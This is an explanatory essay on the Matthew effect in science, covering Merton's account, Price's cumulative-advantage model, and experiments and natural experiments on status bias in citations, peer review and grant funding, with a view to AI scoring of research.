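# The Matthew effect in AI scoring of research for funding

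## What is the Matthew effect in science?

The Matthew effect is the tendency of well-known scientists to receive more credit or resources than lesser-known scientists for work of the same quality. Robert K. Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, named it in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more and those who have little lose even that. Researchers now also use the term in education, welfare policy and the study of ageing, but it still mainly refers to the distribution of citations, prizes, jobs and grants in science.

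The effect also matters for the newer practice of using AI models to score papers and grant proposals. These models learn from what scientists have written, cited and approved. If human judgement favours famous scientists, a model could learn the same bias, though it might avoid it if it never sees who wrote a paper. Testing this requires a clear definition of the effect, but the literature uses the name for several different things.

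### Merton's argument

In Merton's account, the main reward in science is recognition from other scientists, and the number of top honours is fixed. His example was the French Academy, which has forty seats. Descartes, Molière, Rousseau and Proust never held one, and they are said to have occupied the "forty-first chair", a phrase older than Merton's work. The phrase also fits scientists who never won a Nobel Prize, including Mendeleev, Josiah Willard Gibbs and Oswald Avery. Committees sometimes misjudge, but Merton thought most of these exclusions happened because a good generation produces more first-rate work than there are prizes. Laureates keep the title for life and get better facilities for further research, so a choice between near-equals creates a lasting difference in resources.

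Most of the evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman, who had interviewed American Nobel laureates at length in the early 1960s for her doctoral dissertation at Columbia. The laureates repeatedly told her that credit tends to go to people who are already famous. "The world is peculiar in this matter of how it gives credit," one physicist said. Merton gave this testimony more weight than the usual complaints because the laureates themselves benefited from the pattern they described.

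They described it as occurring mainly in joint work and duplicate discoveries. A laureate in chemistry said that people who saw his name on a paper remembered it and forgot the others. A laureate in medicine said that when he read papers by unfamiliar authors, he noticed the senior scientist thanked at the end and filed the work under that person's laboratory. This can hurt a junior co-author who applies for a job, since the hiring committee cannot tell how much of the work was the junior's own. Some laureates tried to counteract the effect by leaving their names off papers or, as Zuckerman found, by giving a collaborator first place in the author list. This seems not to have helped much. One said that even with his name last, people would credit him with the whole thing. Junior authors who go on to do good independent work tend to get credit for their early papers after all, which undoes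 some of the harm.

When two scientists of unequal fame independently make the same discovery, the more famous one gets the credit. As a young man, one physicist was irritated to see a famous man praised for something he had also worked out. Later, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton called this a rough-hewn justice, though he conceded in a note that only scientists who eventually become famous get this later credit.

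*The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) explains that joint papers and duplicate discoveries matter because showing that credit favours the famous requires comparing work of the same quality. Both come close to allowing that comparison, though even there the work is only loosely matched. One example is a pair of papers that the geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby wrote together in the 1960s and published back to back, with Hubby's name first on one and Lewontin's first on the other. Lewontin was much better known among the geneticists who read them. Two decades later the Hubby-first paper had about 310 citations and the Lewontin-first paper about 525, and the two men attributed the gap to the Matthew effect. But the Hubby-first paper described a method and the other gave the results of using it on natural populations, so readers may have had more use for the second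 paper.

In the clearest case in Merton's 1968 paper, Lord Rayleigh's name was accidentally missing from a manuscript under review by a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, and the committee rejected it as the work of a crank. When the members discovered who had written it, they found merits in the same text. Merton could not say how often editors and referees behave like this, because the evidence was still largely anecdote and "heavily motivated gossip".

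Merton thought the effect harms the careers of scientists who have not yet made their mark, but he proposed that it may help science as a system of communication, because nobody can read everything and a known name gets a new finding noticed. Surveys he cited found that any one chemist reads about half of one percent of chemistry articles, and that psychologists chose between 15 and 23 percent of their reading by who the authors were. One laureate described a dilemma over a student's paper. If he signs it, the student gets too little credit, and if he does not, nobody might read it. Reputation also affects how carefully scientists read. They expect a paper by Enrico Fermi to be important, so they read it with care and get more out of it, which confirms the expectation.

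The Matthew effect does harm when an important paper comes from someone obscure. The Royal Society rejected John James Waterston's paper on molecular velocity as "nothing but nonsense", and Mendel's work on heredity was ignored. In such cases, Merton wrote, the effect becomes an idol of authority and holds knowledge back. He had no estimate of whether the gains outweigh the losses. His figures on visibility came from a survey of more than 1,300 physicists. Of these, 85 percent knew the work of the Nobel laureates on a list, while 17 percent knew the work of physicists with no awards. One would expect a similar gap even if prestige didn't help a particular paper find readers, and Merton himself called the evidence tangential.

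In *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, the historian Margaret Rossiter (1993) objected that Merton had called a systematic misallocation of credit functional. This is a little unfair, since his paper also calls the effect dysfunctional for young scientists. She had a better case when she complained that sociologists had attended to the first half of the verse, about the excess of credit at the top, and neglected the second. She proposed the name "Matilda effect", after the suffragist Matilda Joslyn Gage, for the under-recognition of women in science. A leading case was the physicist Lise Meitner, who got no share of Otto Hahn's Nobel Prize for nuclear fission.

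Rossiter also considered calling it the "Harriet effect", after Harriet Zuckerman, who she thought had done most of the work behind Merton's 1968 paper. Merton published the paper under his name alone and credited Zuckerman in the notes. He later wrote, in a 1973 reprint and again in the 1988 sequel, that it should have appeared under joint authorship. Rossiter dropped the name because Zuckerman, by then a full professor at Columbia, was not obscure.

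### Advantage that accumulates

The sequel is largely about a related idea, cumulative advantage. An early gain in training, position or resources raises the chance or the size of later gains, so the gap between those with more and those with less widens until something counteracts it. This can happen even if nobody misjudges anything. A young physicist who publishes early, through ability or luck, gets a post in a rich department, where the equipment, free time and colleagues make the next paper easier to write.

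Merton worried particularly about people who never appear in the record. Schools and universities reward students who are good for their age, so a student who would have matured later may drop out first, especially if the family is poor. In one sample of 120 university physicists, thirty had started slowly, and five of those became highly productive. Merton said that whether five in thirty is few or many is a matter of judgement. The sample also excluded anyone who had already left university physics.

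Evidence that gaps widen over a career was mixed. Paul Allison and John Stewart compared about two thousand American scientists at different career ages and found publications and citations more unequal among the older ones. Allison and others later followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists over time and found that inequality grew in publications but not in citations. They could not explain the difference.

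The figures in Merton's two papers also give no sign that funding was becoming ever more concentrated. Ten institutions received 38 percent of federal support in 1962, according to the first paper, and ten universities received 28 percent of federal funds for academic research in 1981, according to the second, though the two figures may not count quite the same money. Merton offered some guesses about why. Talented people may not want to work in the shadow of too many others, a poorer university can put its money into a few fields and compete there, and governments come under democratic pressure to spread grants around.

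### Three claims under one name

People who use the term "Matthew effect" may mean that outcomes in science are unequal, that judges favour higher-status researchers when the quality of the work is equal, or that advantage compounds over time. Any of these can be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Counting citations is enough to show that outcomes are unequal. Merton cites a count of about nineteen million natural-science articles from the two decades up to 1980, in which 0.3 percent collected more than a hundred citations, while 58 percent of those with any citations had exactly one. As Rossiter observed, everybody accepts the skew, and the dispute is over what it means. The papers at the top may be better, or their authors may be better placed. Outcomes can be unequal even when nobody judges the candidates. If a hundred equally good candidates drew lots for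 forty seats, sixty would end up in the "forty-first chair", excluded despite being as good as those who got seats.

Testing for bias in judgement requires keeping the work fixed and changing only the status signal, meaning the name, institution or past record attached to it. Rayleigh's manuscript provides one such comparison, and an experimenter can create more by sending reviewers the same text under different names. Counts of citations or awards alone cannot establish whether judgement is biased, because famous scientists may write better papers on average, and reputation already affects most available measures of quality.

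Evidence of compounding has to follow scientists over time and show that an early gain led to later ones. A widening gap is not enough to show this. If one scientist writes three papers a year and another writes one, they will be twenty papers apart after ten years and forty apart after twenty, even if neither has benefited from earlier papers. The informative cases are those where chance, or something close to it, gives one of two similar people a head start, as when two applicants land just on either side of a funding line.

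Separating status from quality is hard even where performance is recorded in detail, as in professional basketball. In *There Is Cumulative Status Bias and Status Entrenchment in NBA Awards*, Biegert, Kühhirt and Van Lancker (2026) defend their earlier finding of status bias in All-Star elections against a published critique. Part of the dispute is whether to look at a player's accumulated honours or at the most recent one, which they consider better for separating status from quality.

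Merton did not use the two terms consistently. His 1968 paper presents cumulative advantage as an institutional version of the Matthew effect, while the sequel uses "Matthew effect" for the skewed credit and "cumulative advantage" for the compounding. *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis* (2015) instead treats cumulative advantage as a process within one person's life and the Matthew effect as a pattern across people. The sequel's distinction is more useful for questions about scoring, because a scorer's bias towards status and the compounding of advantage can each occur without the other.

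### Price's model

In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, modelled mathematically how far compounding alone can go. He assumed that a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the successes it already has. If only citations counted as successes, an uncited paper could never be cited, so he counted publication as the first success. A paper with $k$ citations therefore has weight $k + 1$.

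Suppose five equally good papers come out together. Each has weight 1, so each has a 20 percent chance of getting the first citation. Paper A happens to get it. A now has weight 2 out of a total of 6, which gives it a 33 percent chance of the next citation, against 17 percent for each of the others. If A gets that one too, its chance rises to 43 percent (3 in 7) and the chance for each of the others falls to 14 percent, even though all five papers are equally good.

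Price used urns to model a large population of papers. Each paper has an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. Drawing red is a success, and the ball goes back with an extra red ball. Drawing black ends that paper's run. The chance of success is 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third, and $(n+1)/(n+2)$ after $n$ successes. Multiplying the chances for the first $n$ draws gives $1/(n+1)$, the expected share of papers that reach at least $n$ successes. The table shows the results for 1,200 papers alongside those for the same game with urns that never change, where the chance of success is always 1/2.

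| Successes | Papers, if each success raises the odds | Papers, if the odds stay even |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 600 | 600 |
| at least 3 | 300 | 150 |
| at least 9 | 120 | about 2 |
| at least 99 | 12 | effectively none |

All 1,200 urns started out identical, so the dozen papers at the bottom of the middle column are there because of early luck and the rule that rewards it.

In Price's fuller version, new papers keep arriving, and each new citation goes to a paper with probability proportional to the successes it already has. The share of papers with exactly $n$ successes is then proportional to the Beta function $B(n, m+2)$, where $1/m$ is the mean number of citations per paper. For large $n$, this share falls off roughly as $n^{-(m+2)}$. An index covering one year of citations has a mean of about one, so $m$ is about 1 and the exponent about 3, which means papers with twice as many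 citations should be about eight times rarer. Price's count of nearly 1.9 million papers in the 1967 index gave an exponent of 3.2.

A close fit like that is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (2014) points out that curves of this shape, known as power laws, can arise in more than one way. Large differences in quality might produce a similar curve. Price also saw that the process was too slow. He put the growth of the literature at about 7 percent a year, which means that each success leads to only 0.07 new ones a year, and a paper needs about fourteen successes before it earns one citation a year. No new paper could become famous at that rate. Price therefore supposed that other scientists judge a paper soon after it appears, and that the first pulse of citations they give it determines most of its later history. He used the size of that pulse as a measure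 of "quality", a word he put in quotation marks. But if Merton was right about how scientists choose what to read, the author's name would also have its greatest effect on that first pulse, and Price's model does not separate the effect of the name from the effect of quality.

Unlike the Gospel verse, Price's model has no penalty for failure. In the older urn scheme that Price identified with Merton's effect, drawing a black ball, which represents failure, adds another black ball and makes further failure more likely. Price left this out because he reasoned that going uncited is not an event, and he found that the model fitted the data without it. This may be reasonable for papers, but a lack of success is certainly an event for a scientist whose contract runs out. Price himself suggested that authors whose first papers go unnoticed tend to stop publishing.

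### The same songs in eight worlds

Researchers can't easily test whether the most successful papers deserved their success, because the history of science has happened only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by studying pop music. They built a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

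This design provides a measure of quality that does not depend on earlier success, which citation data lack. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who chose independently. They then measured its success in each of the eight worlds, where people could see one another's choices, by its share of downloads there. They ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the page listed them from most to least downloaded, which made the signal of other people's choices stronger.

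In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the independent listeners, and the inequality was greater in the second run. Success was also harder to predict. A song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, although the songs and the kinds of people were the same throughout. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

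Because the worlds initially differed only by chance, the experiment is good evidence that feedback alone makes outcomes more unequal and more arbitrary. The comparison between the two runs is less secure, because the second run drew a different crowd (74 percent female, against 36 percent in the first) and a song at the top of a list may get more plays just because of its position. Teenagers choosing free songs are also very different from a grant panel, and the signal was a song's popularity, not its maker's reputation. The limit on prediction plausibly carries over to science. Salganik and colleagues conjectured that experts fail to pick hits because the outcome isn't fixed in advance, so another run with the same songs and the same public would have produced different winners. If citations behave similarly, even a perfect judge of a paper's quality could predict its citation count only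 roughly.

A follow-up by Salganik and Watts, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), tested the effect of false popularity rankings. They showed some of the 12,207 participants an inverted ranking, in which unpopular songs looked like hits. The inversion did not last across the market as a whole, but for most individual songs the false popularity became real over time, as later downloads seemed to confirm it.

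## Do citations and reviewers reward status as well as quality?

AI scorers are models that give a paper or proposal a score, a rank or an accept/reject recommendation. They learn what good research looks like mainly from how often scientists cited a paper and how reviewers rated it.

### Citations before and after a prize

In *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (2021), Mathias Wullum Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen found that the share of citations going to the most-cited 1 percent of scientists rose from 14 percent in 2000 to 21 percent in 2015. Their data covered about 26 million papers and four million authors in 118 natural and medical disciplines, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*. This alone shows only that outcomes have become more unequal. In Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations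 go to the elite*, one of the two researchers suggested that huge teams, interdisciplinary work and better computing might all have contributed, but added that establishing the link would take more research.

Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022), in *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries*, came closer to comparing similar research. They used nearly 20 million papers to find countries with closely similar abstracts, then checked whether citations between those countries matched that similarity. Leading countries increasingly got more citations than others doing similar research. But similar abstracts don't guarantee similar quality, since two teams can describe much the same experiment when only one did it well.

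A better test keeps the paper the same and changes only its author's status. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012), a working paper that *Management Science* published in 2014, uses appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) for this test. HHMI, a private foundation, gives selected biomedical researchers large budgets for five years at a time and lets them add its name to their affiliation. The money may well improve their later work, but it can't improve a paper already in print. If that paper starts to gain citations faster than similar papers, the author's new status is a plausible cause.

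Finding similar papers to compare is difficult. Azoulay and colleagues started with 424 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1984 and 2003, and drew their comparison group from 2,375 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields. For each paper that an HHMI scientist had published before appointment, they looked for a twin by a scientist in the comparison group. The twin had to come from the same journal and year, with about as many authors and a nearly identical citation history up to the year before the appointment. The prize-winner also had to hold the same place on the author list (first, middle or last) as the HHMI scientist. Only 3,636 of the 7,469 papers had a twin. They then removed self-citations and compared each pair year by year.

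Before the appointment, the two groups gained citations at almost the same rate. Over the ten years after it, the average HHMI paper went from 21 citations to about 61, and its twin went from 20 to about 56. The appointment therefore added about four citations per paper, roughly a tenth of what the twins gained. *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, from MIT News, gives a similar figure of 12 percent for the published version.

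Nearly all of this gain went to papers from the year before the appointment. These gained about 24 extra citations over ten years, which would move a typical paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. The boost was largest in the first year, at about three citations, and then slowly shrank. For older papers the graphs show no boost, though a regression suggests a small one for some of them.

The effect is smaller than readers of Merton may expect. One reason is that looser comparisons count the effect of better work as an effect of status. When Azoulay and colleagues compared papers written after the appointment, matching the scientists but not the journals, the HHMI papers had about ten more citations. Requiring both papers to come from the same journal removed more than a third of the gap. That requirement may correct too much, because a famous name may also help a paper get into a good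 journal, and the stricter comparison would exclude that benefit.

The other reason is that everyone in the study was already prominent, so the effect of an appointment is a poor guide to the gap between a Nobel laureate and an unknown researcher. Among papers from the year before appointment, the boost was about 2.9 citations a year for less-cited investigators and only 0.3 for more-cited ones.

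The matching behind this result is least reliable where the effect appears, because a paper from the year before the appointment has hardly any citation history. The HHMI panel might have recognised a strong new paper before the citations showed it, in which case the later citations would partly reflect quality. Azoulay and colleagues found that most of the extra citations did not come from the kind of elite scientists who sit on the panel. This makes it unlikely that the panel was simply citing its own choices, but it doesn't rule out that the panel recognised better papers early.

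A natural experiment by Simcoe and Waguespack helps separate the effect of status from that of quality. Proposals for internet standards sometimes appeared with "et al." in place of some authors' names, more or less at random. Hiding a high-status author's name reduced downloads more than hiding a low-status author's name did. But downloads measure attention, which is only the first step towards a citation.

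### The same paper under two names

Reviewers are easier to experiment on than citations. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real finance manuscript by two economists at Chapman University. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, had about 54,000 Google Scholar citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the manuscript. Some saw only Smith's name, as corresponding author, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. None of them could find the paper online.

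Reviewers accepted more often when the invitation named Smith. Of those who replied, 38.5 percent agreed, against 28.5 percent when it named Inoua and 30.7 percent when it named nobody. This complicates any comparison of scores, because people who agree to review an unknown author may differ from those who agree to review a laureate. Huber and colleagues therefore based the main comparison on 313 reports from reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author and saw a name, if any, only on the manuscript.

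| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

The effect is very large, with the laureate's name helping the paper and the novice's name hurting it. When the paper carried Smith's name, reviewers also rated it higher on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the information was new and whether the evidence supported the conclusions.

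The penalty for the novice was smaller in ordinary review, where the invitation already shows the author. People who agreed to review Inoua's paper after seeing the name were more lenient, and the remaining difference from anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained. The study tested only one manuscript in one field, with an extreme gap in fame. Names can also suggest national origin, so obscurity may not fully explain the harsher treatment of Inoua.

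*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports the best-known experiment on the size of the effect across many papers and more ordinary differences in standing. The experiment randomly split the reviewers for a computer science conference on web search and data mining into two equal groups. One group could see the authors' names (single-blind review) and the other could not (double-blind review). Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

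When reviewers saw names, the odds of a positive recommendation rose by a factor of 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top-50 university and 2.10 for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A factor of 1.63 would raise a 30 percent chance to 41 percent, and a factor of 2.10 would raise it to 47 percent. Reviewers who saw names gave nearly the same scores on average as those who didn't, so the names seem to have changed which papers reviewers favored without making them more generous overall. In Huber's experiment, showing Smith's name multiplied the odds of escaping rejection by about 3.2 compared with showing no name.

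These estimates are less secure than they look because reviewers chose which papers to bid for. Those who saw names favoured papers from top universities and companies, so a paper's two pairs of reviewers may have differed in their interests as well as in what they could see.

The other problem is that Tomkins and colleagues used a noisy measure of quality to separate it from fame. They relied on the scores of each paper's two double-blind reviewers, which correlated with each other at only 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers, a noisy measure captures only part of that advantage, and the analysis attributes some of the rest to fame even if nobody is biased. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that under plausible conditions this kind of test produces too many false positives. The WSDM result is therefore probably right about the direction of the effect but may exaggerate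 its size.

Grant reviewers have more reason to consider the applicant, because they are judging whether that person can carry out the work. In *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, Wennerås and Wold (1997) examined how the Swedish Medical Research Council scored 114 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships. The Independent reported that they had to go to court to get the records. They measured each applicant's productivity by publications, weighted by the standing of the journals, and tested whether it explained the scores for scientific competence.

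Applicants' productivity did not fully explain their competence scores. A woman had to be about 2.5 times as productive as a man to get the same score. Applicants with a tie to a committee member also scored higher, an advantage about as large as being male. The rules barred committee members from scoring applicants they were connected with, so the extra points came from the other members.

This evidence concerns gender and connections more than fame, so it is closer to Rossiter's Matilda effect than to Merton's work on laureates. It is also observational, because Wennerås and Wold could not test the same application under a different name, and the sample is small, with 114 applicants in one funding round. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), who had AI models rescore the same applications in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, note that the panels also seem to have considered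 where the applicant would work, which a publication count does not capture.

Other experiments found much less status bias. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract. They changed only the authors' affiliation, to a high-status American university, a lower-status American one or a lower-status one abroad. The average ratings barely changed, and the results are consistent with a difference of at most about 0.3 points on a 16-point scale. Only two of the 36 comparisons were statistically significant, and one of those favoured the lower-status university.

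Several things could explain the difference from Huber's result. Readers learn less from a university's name than from a laureate's, an abstract takes a few minutes to judge, and the ratings had no consequences. Nielsen and colleagues accept that the effect may be larger when reviewers have something at stake.

Trials with real submissions show that reviewers respond to status in some settings, but they don't provide a single estimate of how much. Tomkins and colleagues describe Rebecca Blank's experiment at the *American Economic Review*, which randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well either way, while those in the middle did better when reviewers could see who they were. A more recent randomised trial at an ecology journal, *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions*,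 found that authors from richer countries had an advantage only when reviewers knew their identities.

### Work that is too new

Unusual work also tends to be undervalued in peer review and citation counts, whoever wrote it. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan followed papers from 2001 for fifteen years, and called a paper novel if its references paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most-cited 1 percent after fifteen years, but they had no such advantage in the first three. They also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, and much of their recognition came from outside their own field. Anyone who judges papers by their early citations will therefore tend to miss some that later become the most cited.

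Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), found something similar in grant review. They randomly assigned 150 short medical research proposals to 142 experts, about fifteen each. The experts gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own speciality, perhaps because experts see more flaws in work they know well. The researchers hid the applicants' names, so status can't explain the lower scores for novel proposals. But the experiment doesn't show that those proposals deserved better, because it didn't track their outcomes.

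Status also seems to matter more for novel work. In the HHMI study, the appointment added about 2.3 citations a year to the more novel papers published just before it and about 0.8 to the rest. The boost was also about twice as large in lower-impact journals as in prestigious ones. When readers can't easily tell how good a paper is, they seem to rely more on who wrote it, which would put unknown scientists with unusual ideas at a disadvantage.

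### Is status good evidence of quality?

Relying on the author's name may be sensible, because reviewers make large errors and good scientists tend to keep doing good work. A reviewer who ignores an author's record loses useful information.

A simple model shows how much weight the record might deserve. Suppose a reviewer's score $s$ is the paper's true quality plus random error, and that the scores of two independent reviewers correlate at $r$. The best estimate of the paper's quality is then

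$$r\,s + (1-r)\,m,$$

where $m$ is the average for papers by comparable authors. With the correlation of 0.38 from WSDM, the reviewer should give a weight of 0.38 to the paper as read and 0.62 to the authors' usual standard. If papers by famous authors are on average half a standard deviation better, two papers that the reviewer liked equally should get estimates about 0.3 standard deviations apart. A reviewer who follows this rule makes smaller errors on average, and still gives the same text different marks under different names.

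We can't tell from Huber's experiment whether reviewers were prejudiced or reasonably treated a famous name as evidence of quality. The experiment does show the Matthew effect as Merton defined it, since the same work got more credit under the more famous name. Some of the details look more like a halo effect, the tendency to let one good impression colour everything else, and Huber and colleagues interpret their results that way. For example, reviewers thought better of the figures and tables when they saw Smith's name, although they could judge these directly. The HHMI study has the same limitation, because appointment by an expert committee is information about a scientist, and readers might reasonably respond by going back to that scientist's latest paper.

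In the same model, reviewers can together give status too much weight without any one of them making a mistake. Three independent readings are more reliable than one, so with the same correlation, an editor who pools them should give the author's record a weight of only about 0.35. But if each reviewer has already given the record a weight of 0.62, averaging their scores keeps it at 0.62, nearly twice what it should be. The record is also based on earlier scores and citations, which may already include a bonus for status.

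To test whether status improves judgement, researchers have to score the same submissions with and without names and see which scores better predict how the work turns out. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* did this with 530 submissions to an academic conference. Reviewers who saw names favoured submissions with more senior co-authors and marked down Asian first authors relative to white ones. Both sets of scores predicted eventual publication about equally well, and neither predicted the quality of the talks. If the preferences had reflected real knowledge about quality, the scores given with names should have been better predictors. The working-paper version, *Blinded versus unblinded review*, concludes that the reviewers' preferences did not come from well-calibrated beliefs.

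This study is the best evidence against the idea that seeing names helps reviewers. If journal reviewers also favour well-known authors, using publication as the outcome should have made the scores given with names look better than they were, yet they had no clear advantage. But the scores were noisy, and the two methods agreed on only 40 percent of the top submissions, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also covers only one conference, and a panel that awards five years of funding might learn more from an applicant's record than a conference reviewer does.

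*Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) supports the same conclusion with weaker evidence. It covers 5,027 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference that began hiding authors' names in 2018. After the change, the scores of the most prestigious authors fell. Papers that the conference rejected while names were visible went on to get more citations than papers it rejected afterwards, which suggests that double-blind review was better at identifying weak papers. But the field also changed quickly in those years, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effects of that from the effects of hiding names. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality here, because they may reward the same status that the conference was trying to hide.

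### What a citation count is made of

Quality clearly contributes to a paper's citation count, because scientists build on results that work. But the count also depends on how many people work on the topic. Crespo, Li and Ruiz–Castillo (2013), in *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality*, estimated from 4.4 million articles that differences in citation habits between 22 broad fields account for 14 percent of all citation inequality. Field normalisation, which compares papers only with others from the same field and year, can remove this part. Papers on fashionable topics within a field still have an advantage.

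Status also adds to a paper's citation count. The HHMI study estimates the effect at about a tenth for scientists who were already eminent, and considerably more for recent papers by the less established among them. It could be much higher for unknown scientists, but nobody has measured that with a comparable design. Field normalisation doesn't correct for this, because it compares famous and obscure authors in the same field with each other.

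The rest of a paper's citation count is luck, including who happened to notice the paper early. Price's model can't be used to measure how much of an actual count is luck, because real papers differ in quality. But the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues suggests that luck may account for a large share when the work is of middling quality.

No study has divided a citation count into exact shares due to quality, topic, status and luck, and there may be no fixed shares because these factors affect one another. Status matters more when quality is hard to judge, and early luck has a larger effect when the topic is fashionable, because the audience is larger. A lucky paper also makes its author better known, and that status helps the author's next paper get cited.

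## Does winning one grant make the next more likely?

An early success could matter more in grants than in citations, because a grant pays for the work on which later panels will judge the applicant. Scientists who have won one grant go on to win more grants than those who haven't. But good scientists would win repeatedly anyway, so a fair test has to compare winners with rejected applicants who were just as good when they applied.

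If a first grant helps win another, it could do so in two ways. Winners may apply again more often (the application route), or reviewers may give them higher scores when they do (the review route). The distinction matters because an AI scorer takes over some of the reviewers' work but doesn't decide who applies.

### Either side of the funding line

Suppose a funder ranks 100 proposals by review score and has money for 20. Proposals 20 and 21 may be a tenth of a point apart, and different reviewers could easily have reversed their order, but only proposal 20 gets funded. In a near-miss comparison, researchers gather many applicants who scored just above or below the cutoff, check that the two groups had similar records before the decision, and follow both for years. If the narrow winners later do better, the award is the likely cause, because little else separated the groups.

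Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. If $s$ is the review score, $c$ the funding line and $Y$ a later outcome, such as winning another grant, then

$$\text{effect of the award} = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid s] \;-\; \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid s],$$

which is the average outcome just above the line minus the average just below it. Later success usually rises gradually with the score, since higher-rated applicants tend to be better. A sudden jump at the line suggests that the award itself made a difference.

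The key assumption is that nothing else about the applicants changes abruptly at the funding line. It would fail if applicants could push their own scores over the line, which is hard when outside reviewers set them, or if a panel picked out the borderline applicants it thought most promising. When a funder departs from the ranking only occasionally, researchers can compare everyone just above the line with everyone just below it, regardless of who was funded, and divide the difference in later success by the difference in the chance of a grant. If crossing the line raises the chance of a grant by 50 percentage points and the chance of later success by 5, the effect of a grant is about 10 points. But according to *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, the design has limits when a funder skips several competitive proposals to reach others that better fit its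 priorities.

Even when the assumption holds, the result applies only to applicants near the funding line, not to those who would clear it easily or rank last. The method also measures the combined effect of the money, free time, encouragement and CV entry that come with a grant, so an increase in later funding doesn't show which of them mattered.

### The Dutch grants

The best-known study of this kind is *The Matthew effect in science funding* by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018). They examined the main grant scheme for young scientists in the Netherlands, through which the national research council, NWO, had awarded €2.4 billion since 2000. The scheme starts with the Veni, a €250,000 grant for people with a recent PhD, and continues with the Vidi, a mid-career grant of up to €800,000. NWO followed the scores strictly, so every winner had a higher score than every loser. Bol and colleagues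 compared Veni winners one or two places above the funding line with losers one or two places below it.

Twenty-six percent of the narrow winners later won a Vidi, compared with 10 percent of the narrow losers. The narrow winners also received more money from the Vidi and three larger Dutch and European grants combined. Leaving out the Veni itself, they had received about €40,000 more than the narrow losers after four years and €180,000 more after eight, by which time their total was more than twice as large. Ten to 16 years after the competition, 28 percent of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the narrow losers. Applicants in neighbouring ranks on the same side of the funding cutoff did about equally well later, so small differences in ability are unlikely to explain the gap.

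Part of the gap arose because losers were less likely to apply for a Vidi: 40 percent did, against 59 percent of winners. Bol and colleagues found that leaving academia or moving abroad did not explain this difference. Dividing the share who won a Vidi by the share who applied gives a success rate of 25 percent for the earlier losers and 44 percent for the earlier winners. The losers' lower application rate therefore accounts for about 30 to 50 percent of the gap, depending on whether the missing applicants would have succeeded at the losers' rate or the winners'.

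The rest comes from the winners' higher success rate, which Bol and colleagues attribute to status. Reviewers of personal grants see the applicant's record, and a previous award looks like a sign of promise. Publications, citations and the h-index (a combined measure of the two) showed no jump at the funding cutoff, so the winners don't seem to have gained their advantage by publishing more or being cited more.

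This argument by elimination leaves out at least one possibility, which Bol and colleagues acknowledge. A Veni also gives winners time to write a better Vidi proposal. The people who applied again may also not be typical of their groups. If only the strongest unsuccessful Veni applicants tried again, winners' advantage with reviewers was even larger than it appears from the two success rates. Reviewers can respond to a name, as Huber and colleagues found with their laureate's manuscript, but nobody has given Dutch panels the same Vidi proposal with and without a Veni on the CV.

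Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) found a similar pattern in Britain, using a weaker method. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, they followed 814 applicants who reached the final stage of early-career competitions at the UK's Medical Research Council. They weighted the winners and losers so that they matched on age, institution, citations, earlier funding and other recorded traits. The winners later received more research income, but overall they did not publish more or get more citations than the losers. Women who won did get more citations than women who lost.

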